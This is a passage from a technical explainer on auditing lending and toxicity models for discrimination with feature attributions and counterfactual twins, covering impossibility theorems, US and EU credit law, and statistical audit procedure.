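The examples so far involve particular models or ways of comparing twins. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) identifies a more general limit. It considers using an attribution to infer how a model behaves near a person's file, for example whether a higher income would raise the score. It proves that integrated gradients and SHAP can't guarantee a better answer than guessing unless the user knows more about the model.

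Their main theorem applies to any attribution method that is complete and linear. They call a method linear if, whenever a score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The feature can take a range of values around the person's own value, and the baseline lies outside the range being studied. A yes/no feature such as sex in most datasets doesn't meet this condition.
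2. The possible models include functions that behave in any way of interest near the person's file and follow straight lines elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this. Linear models don't, and attributions do reveal how they behave.

"No better than random guessing" has a precise meaning here. Suppose a user has to decide from an attribution whether more income raises or lowers the score. Specificity is the probability of recognising a model in which it raises the score, taking the worst case among all such models. Sensitivity is the same worst-case probability for models in which it lowers the score. The theorem states that

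$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

The two therefore can't add up to more than 1. Tossing a coin without looking at the attribution gives 0.5 for each, and always answering "lowers" gives 0 and 1.

Completeness is part of the reason the comparison misses some discrimination. When a score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, completeness and linearity allow only one attribution per feature: the value of that feature's function for the applicant minus its value at the baseline. The function's values elsewhere don't affect the attribution. Suppose an applicant has three years in the job and the baseline is zero years. One model adds one point for every year. Another adds two points for each of the first two years and deducts one for each year after that. The attribution is 3 under both models, but a fourth year would raise the first score and lower the second.

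The plain gradient gives the right answer here, +1 and −1, because it depends only on how the model behaves at the applicant's file. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it is reliable for small enough changes, although it can still fail for larger ones.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often attributions mislead in practice, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained small ReLU networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approvals. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than chance in almost every test, while plain gradients did much better in some. Integrated gradients generally did worse with the average case as the baseline than with the minimum value of every feature. This matters for CEC because its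 baselines are also averages, though of a single group and label.

The proof of these theorems uses fairly simple functions, with only a few linear pieces for each feature, although *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes them as complex functions with many pieces. *Sum-of-Parts* also shows that attributions to single features can fail for even simpler functions if some features are correlated, and recommends attributing scores to groups of features instead.

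### What changes when there are two vectors

The theorems are about reading a single attribution, and the models in the proof don't directly mislead an auditor who compares the attributions of flipped twins. These models add up a separate function of each feature, so if sex is one of the features, it can't change the weight on income. The comparison correctly shows the same contribution from income for both twins.

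The same idea can defeat the comparison if men and women have different scoring curves. Suppose years in the job determine the score as follows:

| Years in job | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man's score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Woman's score | 0 | −1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The score is linear between whole years, and for values of sex between 0 and 1 the model interpolates linearly between the two curves. An applicant has three years in the job, and the baseline is zero years. Years in the job contribute 3 points for both flipped twins and sex contributes 0, whatever the baseline's value for sex. EDiff and the CEC score are both zero, even though a fourth year in the job would raise the man's score by one point and lower the woman's by one.

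A non-zero difference between flipped twins is more informative. Suppose the auditor gives each twin a baseline of the same sex, and the two baselines are otherwise identical. Apart from numerical error, the entries for ordinary features can then differ only if the model's scoring rules for men and women differ by more than a constant added to every score. If the auditor raises an alarm only when those entries differ, no model will be wrongly flagged for using different rules, so specificity is 1. But this test misses the model in the table, so its worst-case sensitivity is 0. The sum is 1, which the theorem's criterion counts as random guessing even though every alarm is correct. The theorems therefore give more reason to distrust a zero difference than a non-zero one. Matched twins don't offer the same assurance, because their ordinary features can differ too.

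A near-zero attribution can mislead even when it isn't compared with another. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values close to zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. Their theorems show that this inference isn't valid in general.

They advise defining the question precisely and then running the model as many times as needed to answer it. To find out whether another year in the job helps women as much as men, the auditor can add a year to both twins' files and compare the four scores from before and after, without computing any attributions. The man's score rises from 3 to 4, while the woman's falls from 3 to 2.

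Broader questions require more runs of the model. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model whose output never changes faster than its inputs, and ask whether changing ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to avoid all false alarms and detect over 90% of such effects. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features the auditor varies together. Direct queries also test only the changes the auditor chooses, so varying income won't reveal a problem with past defaults.

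### Can any explanation certify that a model is fair?

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* goes further and claims that methods for explaining a finished model are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness". It bases this on a proposition about methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. The argument is that two models can give the same outputs for every file an auditor tests and still differ on other files. Integrated gradients also uses the model's gradients, so the proposition as stated doesn't cover it, but the survey's general conclusion drops the restriction to inputs and outputs.

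Access to gradients helps less than it might seem to. Because of implementation invariance, integrated gradients can't reveal anything about a model beyond its scoring function, and they examine that function only along the paths from the baseline to the cases tested. A model can treat women differently on other inputs without changing the result. Passing the test therefore doesn't certify that a model is fair, mainly because the method examines too few inputs, not because it lacks access to the model. More generally, explanations can be made to look fair when the model is not, a risk that *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani et al., 2022) also points out.

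The proposition's argument works only if the auditor's test files don't represent the people whom the model scores in practice. The survey defines fairness as a condition on explanations, so if two models gave every person the same explanation, either both would meet the condition or neither would. The survey is also inconsistent about one of its main sources, a 2020 paper by Anders and colleagues, which it describes in one place as proving a general impossibility and in another as giving only specific constructions.

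The survey's second, causal argument is that unfairness in explanations depends on what a person's explanation would have been if she had belonged to another group, while data on real people record each person in only one group. This is a serious obstacle to auditing with causal twins, but not with flipped twins.

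## When unequal weighting amounts to discrimination

Suppose an auditor has ruled out differences in the inputs and shown that a lender's model really does weigh income, education and debt differently for men and women, as in the loan example at the start. The two applicants have identical files apart from sex, both score 3.5 and both get the loan. The argument that this is still discrimination has four steps:

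1. A lender should treat like cases alike.
2. The two applicants are alike in every respect that matters to the loan.
3. The model applies different criteria to them.
4. The lender therefore wrongs one of them, even though it approves both.

Popoola and Sheppard rely on the principle in step 1, as do Germino and colleagues, and both papers cite the philosopher John Rawls in support. Few people would reject the principle, but it requires very little until someone says which respects matter. It is also purely comparative, so the lender could comply by counting debt as heavily against men as it now does against women, which would not help any woman.

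Step 3 is less solid than it looks. With $a = 1$ for women and $a = 0$ for men, a single formula describes the whole model:

$$\text{score} = (1.5 - 0.75a) \times \text{income} + (0.5 + 1.25a) \times \text{education} - (0.5 + a) \times \text{debt}.$$

The lender can truthfully reply that it applies this one rule to every applicant. The complaint must therefore be that the rule mentions sex, and that sex is no reason to count a debt more heavily. Objecting only that there are two rules isn't enough, because any two rules can be combined this way. Step 2 already assumes that sex is no such reason, so most of the argument depends on whether sex matters to the loan.

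### When a feature predicts repayment differently

Sex can be statistically relevant. Suppose 400 people apply to a lender that approves anyone who is more likely than not to repay. Half of each sex have a long job history and half a short one. Women's short histories more often follow a career break, while men's more often follow a dismissal, so a short history is a worse sign for a man.

| | Men | Women |
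|---|---|---|
| Would repay, long job history | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Would repay, short job history | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Correct decisions, same weight for everyone | 80% | 65% |
| Correct decisions, separate weights | 80% | 75% |

Of the 200 people with short histories, 90 would repay. Because that is only 45%, a group-blind model refuses them all, including the 60 women and 30 men who would have repaid. It deducts 2.4 logits from everyone for a short history. A model with separate weights deducts 3.0 logits from men and 1.8 from women, so it refuses the men and approves the women. This model makes fewer mistakes about women and no more about men.

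A flipped-twin comparison would pass the first model and flag the second, even though the second is more accurate and the first denies credit to more women who are creditworthy. If "alike" means equally likely to repay, a man and a woman with short histories are not alike, and step 2 fails.

Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning*, recommend separate models for this kind of situation. They train one classifier for each group, then choose the combination that does best on a joint measure, which can include fairness between groups as well as accuracy. Because small groups provide little data, they also let each group's classifier learn from the other groups' records. They offer the method for cases where using the protected attribute is ethical and legal, so they assume an answer to the question of when unequal weighting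 amounts to discrimination.

The main objection is that accuracy about groups does not settle what a lender owes an individual. The second model refuses thirty men with short histories who would have repaid, based on how other men repaid, while approving women with the same files.

American credit rules accept this objection for some characteristics but not for others, so predictive value alone doesn't determine whether unequal weights are lawful. *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, prohibits lenders from using statistics about how likely any category of people is to have children and lose income as a result. But a lender may use one scorecard for applicants under 30 and another for everyone else, each based on what predicts repayment in that age group. The scoring system must be statistically sound and must not penalise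 older applicants for their age. Comparing a 25-year-old with a 45-year-old twin could therefore reveal different weights that are lawful.

The lender in the job example could also avoid the choice by asking applicants why their job history is short and weighing the answer the same way for everyone. Sex predicts repayment there only because it stands in for that reason, so a lender that used the reason itself could be more accurate than either model. An auditor who finds unequal weights should therefore check whether the model is missing a feature.

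### Weighting that offsets biased data

Separate weights can also compensate for records that misrepresent one group. A married woman may have managed a household's loans for years while the credit bureau listed them under her husband's name. Her own file then shows less experience than she has, and a model might reasonably give more weight to each account in it.

Regulation B, the CFPB's rules on credit discrimination, deals with this case by correcting the file. A lender that considers credit history must include accounts that both spouses may use or are liable for. If the applicant asks, it must also consider accounts in her husband's name that she can show reflect her own creditworthiness. Correcting the file is more precise than changing the weights because it helps only the women whose files are wrong, but it works only when someone knows what is missing.

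*Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2018) shows what can go wrong with methods that use group membership during training but not when scoring people. In its example, an employer hires on work experience, and the men have more of it. A model trained to equalise hiring rates without using sex as an input gives credit for long hair, which is more common among women. As a result, the employer rejects some short-haired women it would have hired under the original model and hires some long-haired men. Because sex is not an input, a case and its twin with only sex flipped would get identical explanations.

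They conclude that using group membership openly, with a separate threshold for each group, is more accurate for the same degree of equality in outcomes. Separate thresholds have the same effect on decisions as adding a flat bonus to one group's scores. If the score uses one set of weights, an extra year of education is still worth the same number of points to a man and a woman. A lender can therefore reduce a gap in approval rates without changing how much income counts relative to education.

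That bears on the main reply from Germino and colleagues, which is about incentives. They expect that correcting for bias in society will require some difference in treatment, but object that unequal weights reinforce that bias by creating the different incentives described at the start. They want a model to correct for statistical differences between groups without treating similar members of those groups differently, and aim for "the minimal disparity necessary to achieve fair results".

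The incentive argument counts against changing the relative weights, but much less against a flat bonus, which does not change the reward for each feature. However, EDiff penalises both. Germino and colleagues also do not explain how to find the minimum. Their training method weights its three aims equally, so a default setting determines how much disparity remains. And incentives influence people only if they can find out what the lender rewards.

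### Who is harmed when both applicants are approved?

According to step 4, the lender wrongs one of the two applicants, but their equal scores make it hard to say which. If both applicants also receive the same loan on the same terms, neither is worse off on the day of the decision.

The difference may matter the next time they apply. Suppose each takes on three more units of debt and then asks for a second loan. Their files are still identical apart from sex, but the man now scores 2.0 and gets the loan, while the woman scores −1.0 and does not.

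It also affects what the lender tells people it turns down. American lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons on request, if not automatically. Take the weaker file from the opening example, with income and education one standard deviation below average and debt one above:

| Contribution | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| Education | −0.5 | −1.75 |
| Debt | −0.5 | −1.5 |
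| Total | −2.5 | −4.0 |

The lender would tell the man that his income was the main problem and the woman that her education was. Both statements describe the model accurately. If the man raises his income by two standard deviations, he scores 0.5 and gets the loan. If the woman does the same, she still scores only −2.5. Approved applicants normally get no statement of reasons, so they are unlikely to discover that the lender judged them differently.

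The unequal weights may already have harmed other people, such as the woman in the opening section who was refused a loan that a man with the same file got. The approved woman's case is then evidence that the rule is harmful, even if it did not harm her. Popoola and Sheppard suggest that their method can identify individuals for "targeted remediation", but a lender has nothing to refund to someone who got the same loan as her twin, so the remedy would be to change the model.

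Approval can also hide a difference in treatment. Many lenders set the interest rate or credit limit according to the score. Under the flat penalty described in the previous section, the woman and her twin are both approved, but she may pay more for the loan because her score is 0.4 points lower.

If an applicant gets the same terms as her counterfactual twin and never borrows again, the lender wrongs her only if it is wrong in itself to judge someone by a rule that refers to her sex. Many people think it is, and the crowd workers surveyed by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues rated sex among the least fair features to use. But this is a claim about how a lender should regard people, so measuring the attribution difference more precisely can't confirm or refute it.

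### What US credit law forbids

Popoola and Sheppard regard the legal question as settled. They write that the ban on applying different underwriting standards to different groups "maps precisely onto Regime B", the cases where twins get the same prediction for different reasons. They are referring to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which makes it unlawful to discriminate against an applicant "with respect to any aspect of a credit transaction" on the basis of sex, race and several other characteristics (quoted in CFPB, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026).

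They are right that equal approval rates are no defence. The Act isn't limited to refusals. In its commentary, the CFPB states that the general ban also covers the criteria a lender uses to evaluate creditworthiness. A lender who deliberately judged men on their credit scores and women on their employment history would be in serious legal trouble.

Regulation B uses a different test from Regime B. With limited exceptions, a lender may not consider sex or race in any aspect of a credit transaction. A lender whose model takes sex as an input has broken this rule, regardless of the attributions. If the model does not take sex as an input, different explanations for a woman and her matched twin are not in themselves a violation.

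| Lending model | Could twins fall in Regime B? | Position under Regulation B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses sex, with different weights for men and women | Yes | Unlawful, because the lender considers sex |
| Uses sex, but the twins' explanations happen to match | No | Unlawful for the same reason |
| Ignores sex, and matched twins differ on other features | Yes | Not unlawful on that evidence alone |
| Uses separate scorecards for younger and older applicants | Yes | Lawful if it meets the conditions on age |

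Disparate treatment requires less favourable treatment and a protected characteristic as the reason for it. Comparing a case with its flipped twin gives good evidence about the reason, because nothing else in the file has changed. But when both twins get the same score and terms, the comparison doesn't show that either was treated worse. A regulator could still object to the use of sex as an input. An approved applicant who sued in federal court would also have to show a concrete injury, and a difference in attributions alone would probably not be enough.

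Matched twins provide weaker evidence, since their files differ in more than sex. The legal claim fits Popoola and Sheppard's results badly. If discrimination in law began at Regime B, their trained network would have discriminated against 30% of the people in the synthetic data, although there was little reason for it to use group.

The proposed solution, CEC training, also raises a legal question. It uses each person's group to find a twin and to shape the model's weights, even if the finished model never takes the group as an input. Regulation B bars lenders from considering sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction", and it is unclear whether that covers building a model.

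### Disparate impact after July 2026

Until recently, a lender could also be liable for a neutral practice that harmed one group disproportionately, unless the lender had a good business reason for it. This is disparate impact, which Regulation B called the "effects test", and it was the obvious legal basis for challenging a group-blind model that relied on proxies. The test had been in the regulation since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, published by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group.

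The CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B in a rule issued on 22 April 2026. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives 21 July as the date the rule took effect. The regulation now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for an effects test. Neutral criteria count as discrimination only if they serve as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic.

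The CFPB argued that the Act's wording refers to discrimination, not the effects of a lender's actions, and that the old test rested solely on congressional reports. It also worried that fear of liability would lead lenders to consider race and sex when designing their policies. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change. Many opponents argued that the test was important for finding discrimination, particularly as lenders adopt artificial intelligence. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims.

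This greatly changes what an attribution comparison could prove. A network that learns to penalise certain neighbourhoods because they help it predict repayment has no intentions, so a claimant would have to show what the lender intended, which an attribution difference can't do. The case is less clear if the lender learns from an audit that a feature is acting as a proxy for race and keeps using it. Knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it, and the new wording doesn't specify how to treat such a case. Venable reports that the CFPB had already dropped disparate impact from its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

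The same rule also restricted special purpose credit programmes, the main legal way for lenders to use group membership to help a disadvantaged group. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* explains that lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for these programmes. A lender that gave women different weights to offset biased data would therefore struggle to find an exception that allowed it.

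The rule may not last, because on 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of community development groups in Massachusetts asked a federal court to overturn it, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such case.

Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that disparate impact still applies to American lending under the Fair Housing Act, which covers most home loans, and under some state laws. The change therefore matters most for credit cards, car finance and personal loans. A proxy that an auditor finds in a mortgage model may create a legal risk that the same proxy in a car-loan model would not. Fourteen state attorneys general said in September that they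 would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, according to Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. The industry is challenging New Jersey's rule in court and claims that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices, according to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

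### The Federal Reserve's guidance on models

Popoola and Sheppard also cite SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's guidance on managing model risk. They say that under this guidance, models are evaluated mainly through disparate impact tests, and they present their method as a way to fill the gap this leaves. The Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) on 17 April 2026, before their paper appeared in May.

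The new guidance is a poor basis for a fair-lending duty. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Its "outcomes analysis" compares a model's outputs with what later happened, such as predicted defaults with actual ones, and does not compare approval rates between groups. The guidance mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following it.

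It does leave some room for the method, since banks can use "interpretability measures" to check whether a model's design is sound, and comparing attributions between twins could be one of them. If the comparison showed that a model counted debt three times as heavily for one group as for another, the bank would want to know why, whether or not it had broken the law.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in EU law

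European Union law prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination in services such as loans, under Directive 2000/43/EC on race and Directive 2004/113/EC on sex. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of race or sex. Indirect discrimination means using a neutral criterion that puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Different explanations for flipped twins would suggest direct discrimination, but a woman who got the same score and terms as her twin would again find it hard to show less favourable treatment. A group-blind model that marks down certain districts could be indirectly discriminatory even if nobody intended it. The attributions could help identify the criterion responsible, but the disadvantage would have to be proved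 from the outcomes. Accuracy is not a general excuse for using sex. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down, with effect from December 2012, an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums when statistics supported it.

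## How to use the comparison in an audit

Whatever legal standard applies, an auditor first has to establish what the model does. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* proposes a six-step workflow for auditing explanations, which runs from automated measures to checks on whether people can interpret the results. An audit for discrimination can use a different order, because cheap tests on the model's scores may settle the question before anyone computes an attribution:

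1. Find out whether the protected attribute is an input and whether the lender will give access to the model's gradients. If the model is group-blind, flipped twins will always match. Without gradients, the auditor needs baseline Shapley or tests that use only scores.
2. Flip the protected attribute in every available file and record how far each score moves, and in which direction.
3. Choose the twins and the baseline, and write down the reasons before looking at any attributions.
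4. Compute the attributions and check that they add up.
5. Run the control comparisons described earlier, such as pairs of the same sex.
6. Test whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.
7. Find the features responsible.
8. Change those features directly in both files and watch the scores.

### Start with the scores

Step 2 needs only two runs of the model per applicant. The auditor should look at the spread of the gaps as well as their average. In the loan model from the opening section, the score for a man minus the score for a woman with the same file is

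$$0.75 \times \text{income} - 1.25 \times \text{education} + 1.0 \times \text{debt}.$$

The gap is zero for the two approved applicants, but not for most other people. If the three features are uncorrelated, the gaps average zero and have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. An auditor who reported only the average would miss the unequal weights.

A linear regression of the gaps on the three features recovers the coefficients 0.75, −1.25 and 1.0. These are the full changes in weight, whereas integrated gradients with one shared baseline would show half of each. In a neural network, the regression gives only average changes and can miss nonlinear effects. Integrated gradients is therefore most useful when the gaps follow no simple formula, or when the auditor needs to explain one person's case.

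### Choose first, then check the numbers

Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that a different choice of financial features can produce different twins and a different CEC score. An auditor who tries several sets of features could pick the most dramatic or most flattering result. The written record should therefore include the matching features, the maximum distance allowed between twins, the share of people left without a twin, and the baseline.

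The auditor should try several baselines, such as the average file and a few real applicants. When both twins share a baseline, the differences between their attributions always add up to the score gap, so changing the baseline only changes how that gap is split among the features. For flipped twins, it helps to divide each feature's entry by the applicant's signed distance from the baseline on that feature before comparing results across baselines. Otherwise the entry for income can change sign just because the new baseline is above the applicant's income instead of below it.

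The adding-up check must be strict because the auditor will subtract one twin's attribution vector from the other's. If both twins score 3.5 points above the baseline, a 1% error is 0.035 points for each twin. The auditor should keep doubling the number of integration steps until the entries of the difference stop changing.

An auditor can also check whether the explanations are stable. In *GESD*, Popoola and Sheppard test whether one group gets less stable explanations than another. They add small amounts of random noise to a person's file, replace some features with reference values such as the average, and measure how much the explanation changes. An auditor can apply the noise test to matched twins. If a woman's attribution for debt moves by 0.4 points after a trivial change to her file, a difference of 0.3 from her twin means little.

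### Is the difference larger than chance would produce?

An auditor doesn't need a statistical test to compare a single pair of flipped twins. The model always gives the same output for the same input, so any difference between the twins beyond numerical error is real. The auditor does need statistics to generalise from a sample to all applicants, or to compare matched twins, who also differ in other ways.

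A permutation test that keeps the pairs together measures how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. Suppose income contributes less to the woman's score than to the man's in all eight pairs tested. If sex made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to go either way. Only two of the 256 possible patterns have all eight pairs going the same way, so the p-value is 2/256, or about 0.008. With more pairs, a computer reverses the signs of randomly chosen differences thousands of times and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one.

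This doesn't work directly for the CEC score, which is never negative. The auditor can instead take each woman's score with her male twin and subtract her score with an equally distant woman, which gives a difference that can be positive or negative. If one man is the twin of several women, the test should reverse all of his pairs together, because they are not independent evidence.

Testing every feature separately produces false alarms. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For the 36 features in the KDD census data, 0.05 becomes 0.0014. With 999 shuffles, an auditor can't get a p-value below 0.001, which is close to that threshold, so 9,999 is safer. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × rank/36, and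 flags that feature and all those ranked before it. The goal is to keep false alarms to about 5% of the flagged features.

Retraining the model with several random seeds shows whether the pattern comes from the data and design or from chance in training. If debt counts more heavily against women in all ten retrained networks, retraining again won't fix the problem. If it does so in only half of them, the pattern is probably accidental, but it still affects everyone the current model scores. A single run can be misleading on a small dataset such as German Credit, where the equalized odds gap of Popoola and Sheppard's ordinary network averaged 0.210 over five folds, with a standard deviation of 0.110.

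### Find the features and confirm the result

Popoola and Sheppard leave a breakdown of the CEC score by feature to future work. It is easy to compute because the squared score is a quarter of the sum of the squared differences between the scaled entries. But each feature's share can be misleading. In Model 3, where both weights change by one point, the breakdown assigns 34% of the squared score to $x_1$ and 66% to $x_2$. The unscaled difference is a better guide because it gives the two features equal amounts.

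Attributions only suggest where to look, so the auditor should check them by running the model again. For flipped twins, the auditor should add the same amount of debt to both files and compare how far the scores fall. For matched twins, the auditor can give the woman her twin's postcode and see whether her score moves toward his. If it doesn't, the auditor shouldn't report postcode as the cause.

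### Why there is no standard cut-off

No paper proposing these measures establishes a value that separates acceptable from unacceptable models. Wang and colleagues take their 0.10 threshold for outcomes from the AI Fairness 360 software toolkit, and their 0.05 threshold for explanations is only a statistical significance level. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* requires explanations to be completely independent of group, a condition that even a group-blind model can fail.

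*Fairness and Explainability* (2022) calls the link between bias and the distance between groups' explanations controversial. Explanations vary naturally, and judging which features are fair to use requires expert knowledge of each field. The paper compares the quality of the groups' explanations instead.

A single cut-off would also have to work for every baseline, number of features and quality of match. A cut-off low enough to flag the earlier model with reversed weights, which had a CEC score of 0.16, would also flag the group-blind model, which scored 0.58. The auditor can instead compare the result with the controls and report how many decisions or interest rates would change.

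### Simpler tests

Several cheaper tests can replace the comparison for some purposes:

| Test | When it is enough | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap between flipped twins | The question is whether the model uses the attribute and whose score it changes | Proxies, and changes that cancel within one file |
| Interaction terms | The model is a formula with readable weights | Proxies |
| Response curves | The suspicion concerns one or two features | Effects that need several features to change together |
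| Prediction sensitivity | The operator wants to pick cases for human review | Borderline cases |

In a logistic regression, the coefficient on a product such as sex × income is the full change in the weight on income when sex is switched. If the formula contains no product with sex, the auditor can rule out unequal weights without computing any attributions.

To draw response curves, the auditor varies one feature in both twins' files and plots the scores. Parallel curves mean the model applies a flat penalty or none, while different slopes mean it weights the feature differently for each twin. This test would detect the unequal scoring curves in the earlier job-history model, which did not show up in the attributions. Testing twenty features at ten values each takes 400 runs per pair, which is still quick for a small network.

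Prediction sensitivity is an older method for monitoring a model in use. Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Prediction Sensitivity*, train a second network, $A$, to predict a person's group from the same features that the classifier $F$ uses. They then calculate

$$\text{PS}(x) = |\nabla A(x)| \cdot |\nabla F(x)|,$$

which multiplies the sizes of the two slopes for each feature and adds the results. The figure is high when the classifier reacts strongly to features that reveal the group. The monitor raises an alarm if it far exceeds the average from testing, and a person can then review the case. The operator doesn't need to know the applicant's group at that point, but does need both models' gradients, so journalists and other outsiders usually can't use the method.

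To test the method, Maughan and colleagues trained another classifier on data in which each record appeared twice, once for each group. They treated a disagreement between the two classifiers as a sign of unfairness. On Adult Income and COMPAS, the average AUC for predicting disagreement was between 57% and 79% over 30 trials, where guessing would score 50%. Two networks can disagree for reasons unrelated to group, so these figures are uncertain. The researchers acknowledge that the method can also raise false alarms. It ignores the signs of the slopes, so it would penalise the car insurer that subtracts the effect of race from its risk score.

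### An independent test on census data

Two other research groups tested existing explanation methods as bias detectors in 2025. Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict income from three sets of American census records. They explained samples of 50 or 100 people per group and outcome with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple model around each case. They then compared the average contribution of sex for men and women with favourable predictions:

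| Gap between men and women | Adult Income, 1994 | California, 2023 | Louisiana, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of favourable predictions | 0.165 | 0.108 | 0.256 |
| Contribution of sex, LIME | 0.132 | 0.116 | 0.216 |
| Contribution of sex, SHAP | 0.014 | 0.076 | 0.194 |
| Rate of favourable predictions after removing sex | 0.152 | 0.064 | 0.129 |

Both methods gave the largest gap for Louisiana, where outcomes were also the most unequal. But SHAP gave the smallest gap for Adult Income, which had the second-largest outcome gap. Three datasets are too few to show which method is more reliable, but an auditor who used only SHAP could have overlooked a problem in Adult Income.

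Removing sex from the inputs barely reduced the outcome gap on Adult Income because the contributions of marital status and family relationship grew, as SHAP showed. Auditors should keep the signs of the contributions when averaging them, because Papanikou and colleagues also found that averaging absolute values made sex look about equally important for men and women, which hid the fact that it mostly lowered women's chances.

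The study supports using explanations to investigate an outcome gap that the auditor already knows about. It compared group averages rather than counterfactual twins, and it did not use integrated gradients. The researchers also did not know independently how each model treated sex, so they could not calculate how often the explanations were right.

### What changes for text classifiers

A text classifier has no column for race or religion, but the text may reveal them. The counterfactual twin of a comment about a Muslim neighbour is the same comment about a Christian neighbour. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) used such twins to test 16 variants of explanation methods on five language models that classified online comments as toxic or non-toxic.

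For each comment, they swapped the identity term and measured how far the model's probability moved. They then checked whether the attribution to the identity term in the original comment predicted the size of that movement. This tests one explanation against a score gap, so it is only indirect evidence about comparing two explanations. These are the correlations for race in one collection of comments:

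| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, length | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Plain gradient, length | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 |

The researchers trained BERT, a small model, for the task and prompted Qwen3-4B, a larger one. Occlusion hides a word and records the change in the output. The other methods give many attributions per word, because a language model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers. Averaging these attributions lets positive and negative values cancel, while taking the square root of their summed squares ignores signs.

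The attributions add up to the change in score only if the auditor sums them with their signs, so the auditor can use the signed sum to check that they do. To choose comments for closer inspection, the auditor can use the length, which was better at finding biased predictions. Even a correlation of 0.57 leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained.

Explanations were a poor way to choose the fairest of several models. Swapping identity terms in a validation set and measuring the change in probability ranked the models more reliably, and perfectly for the prompted models. It also took less time and memory than integrated gradients, which took 1.8 seconds per comment on Qwen3-4B and about 102 gigabytes of memory across two processors.

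Training a model to reduce its attributions to identity terms made integrated gradients worse at detecting the remaining bias, if the training itself used gradients. The same could happen after CEC training, so an auditor should test a CEC-trained model with response curves or another measure that the training didn't target.

Closing the gap between twins doesn't guarantee equal error rates. When Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues added comments with swapped identity terms to BERT's training data, the average effect of swapping race fell from 3.2 percentage points to 0.5, but the difference in false-negative rates between comments about Black and white people rose from 10 points to 18.

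Text also requires some practical changes to the procedure:

- A swap has to make sense. Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" in a comment about a mosque produces an odd twin, and the word "mosque" still reveals the original religion.
- The replacement may split into more pieces than the original word, so the two attribution vectors may not line up. Adding up the pieces gives each identity term one entry.
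- Sentences have no natural average. A common baseline replaces every word's list of numbers with zeros, which corresponds to no real sentence.

The researchers left out models that write out their reasoning before answering, because the explanations attributed the predictions mainly to the reasoning steps rather than to the comment. For such models, an auditor can swap the identity term, run the model several times on each version and compare the answers.

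### Three findings and how to word them

Suppose an auditor tests the loan model with flipped twins and confirms the result by changing debt directly. A defensible finding would be:

> The model takes sex as an input. In each of 2,000 files, one extra standard deviation of debt lowered the score by 1.5 points with sex set to "female" and by 0.5 points with it set to "male". Changing only the sex entry reversed 140 decisions.

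An auditor would need more evidence to conclude that the model discriminates against women, because education counts more in women's favour than in men's. The auditor would need to report how many of the 140 reversals favoured each sex.

In a second audit, a group-blind model has an average CEC score of 0.52 for mixed pairs and 0.51 for equally distant pairs of women. The auditor could write:

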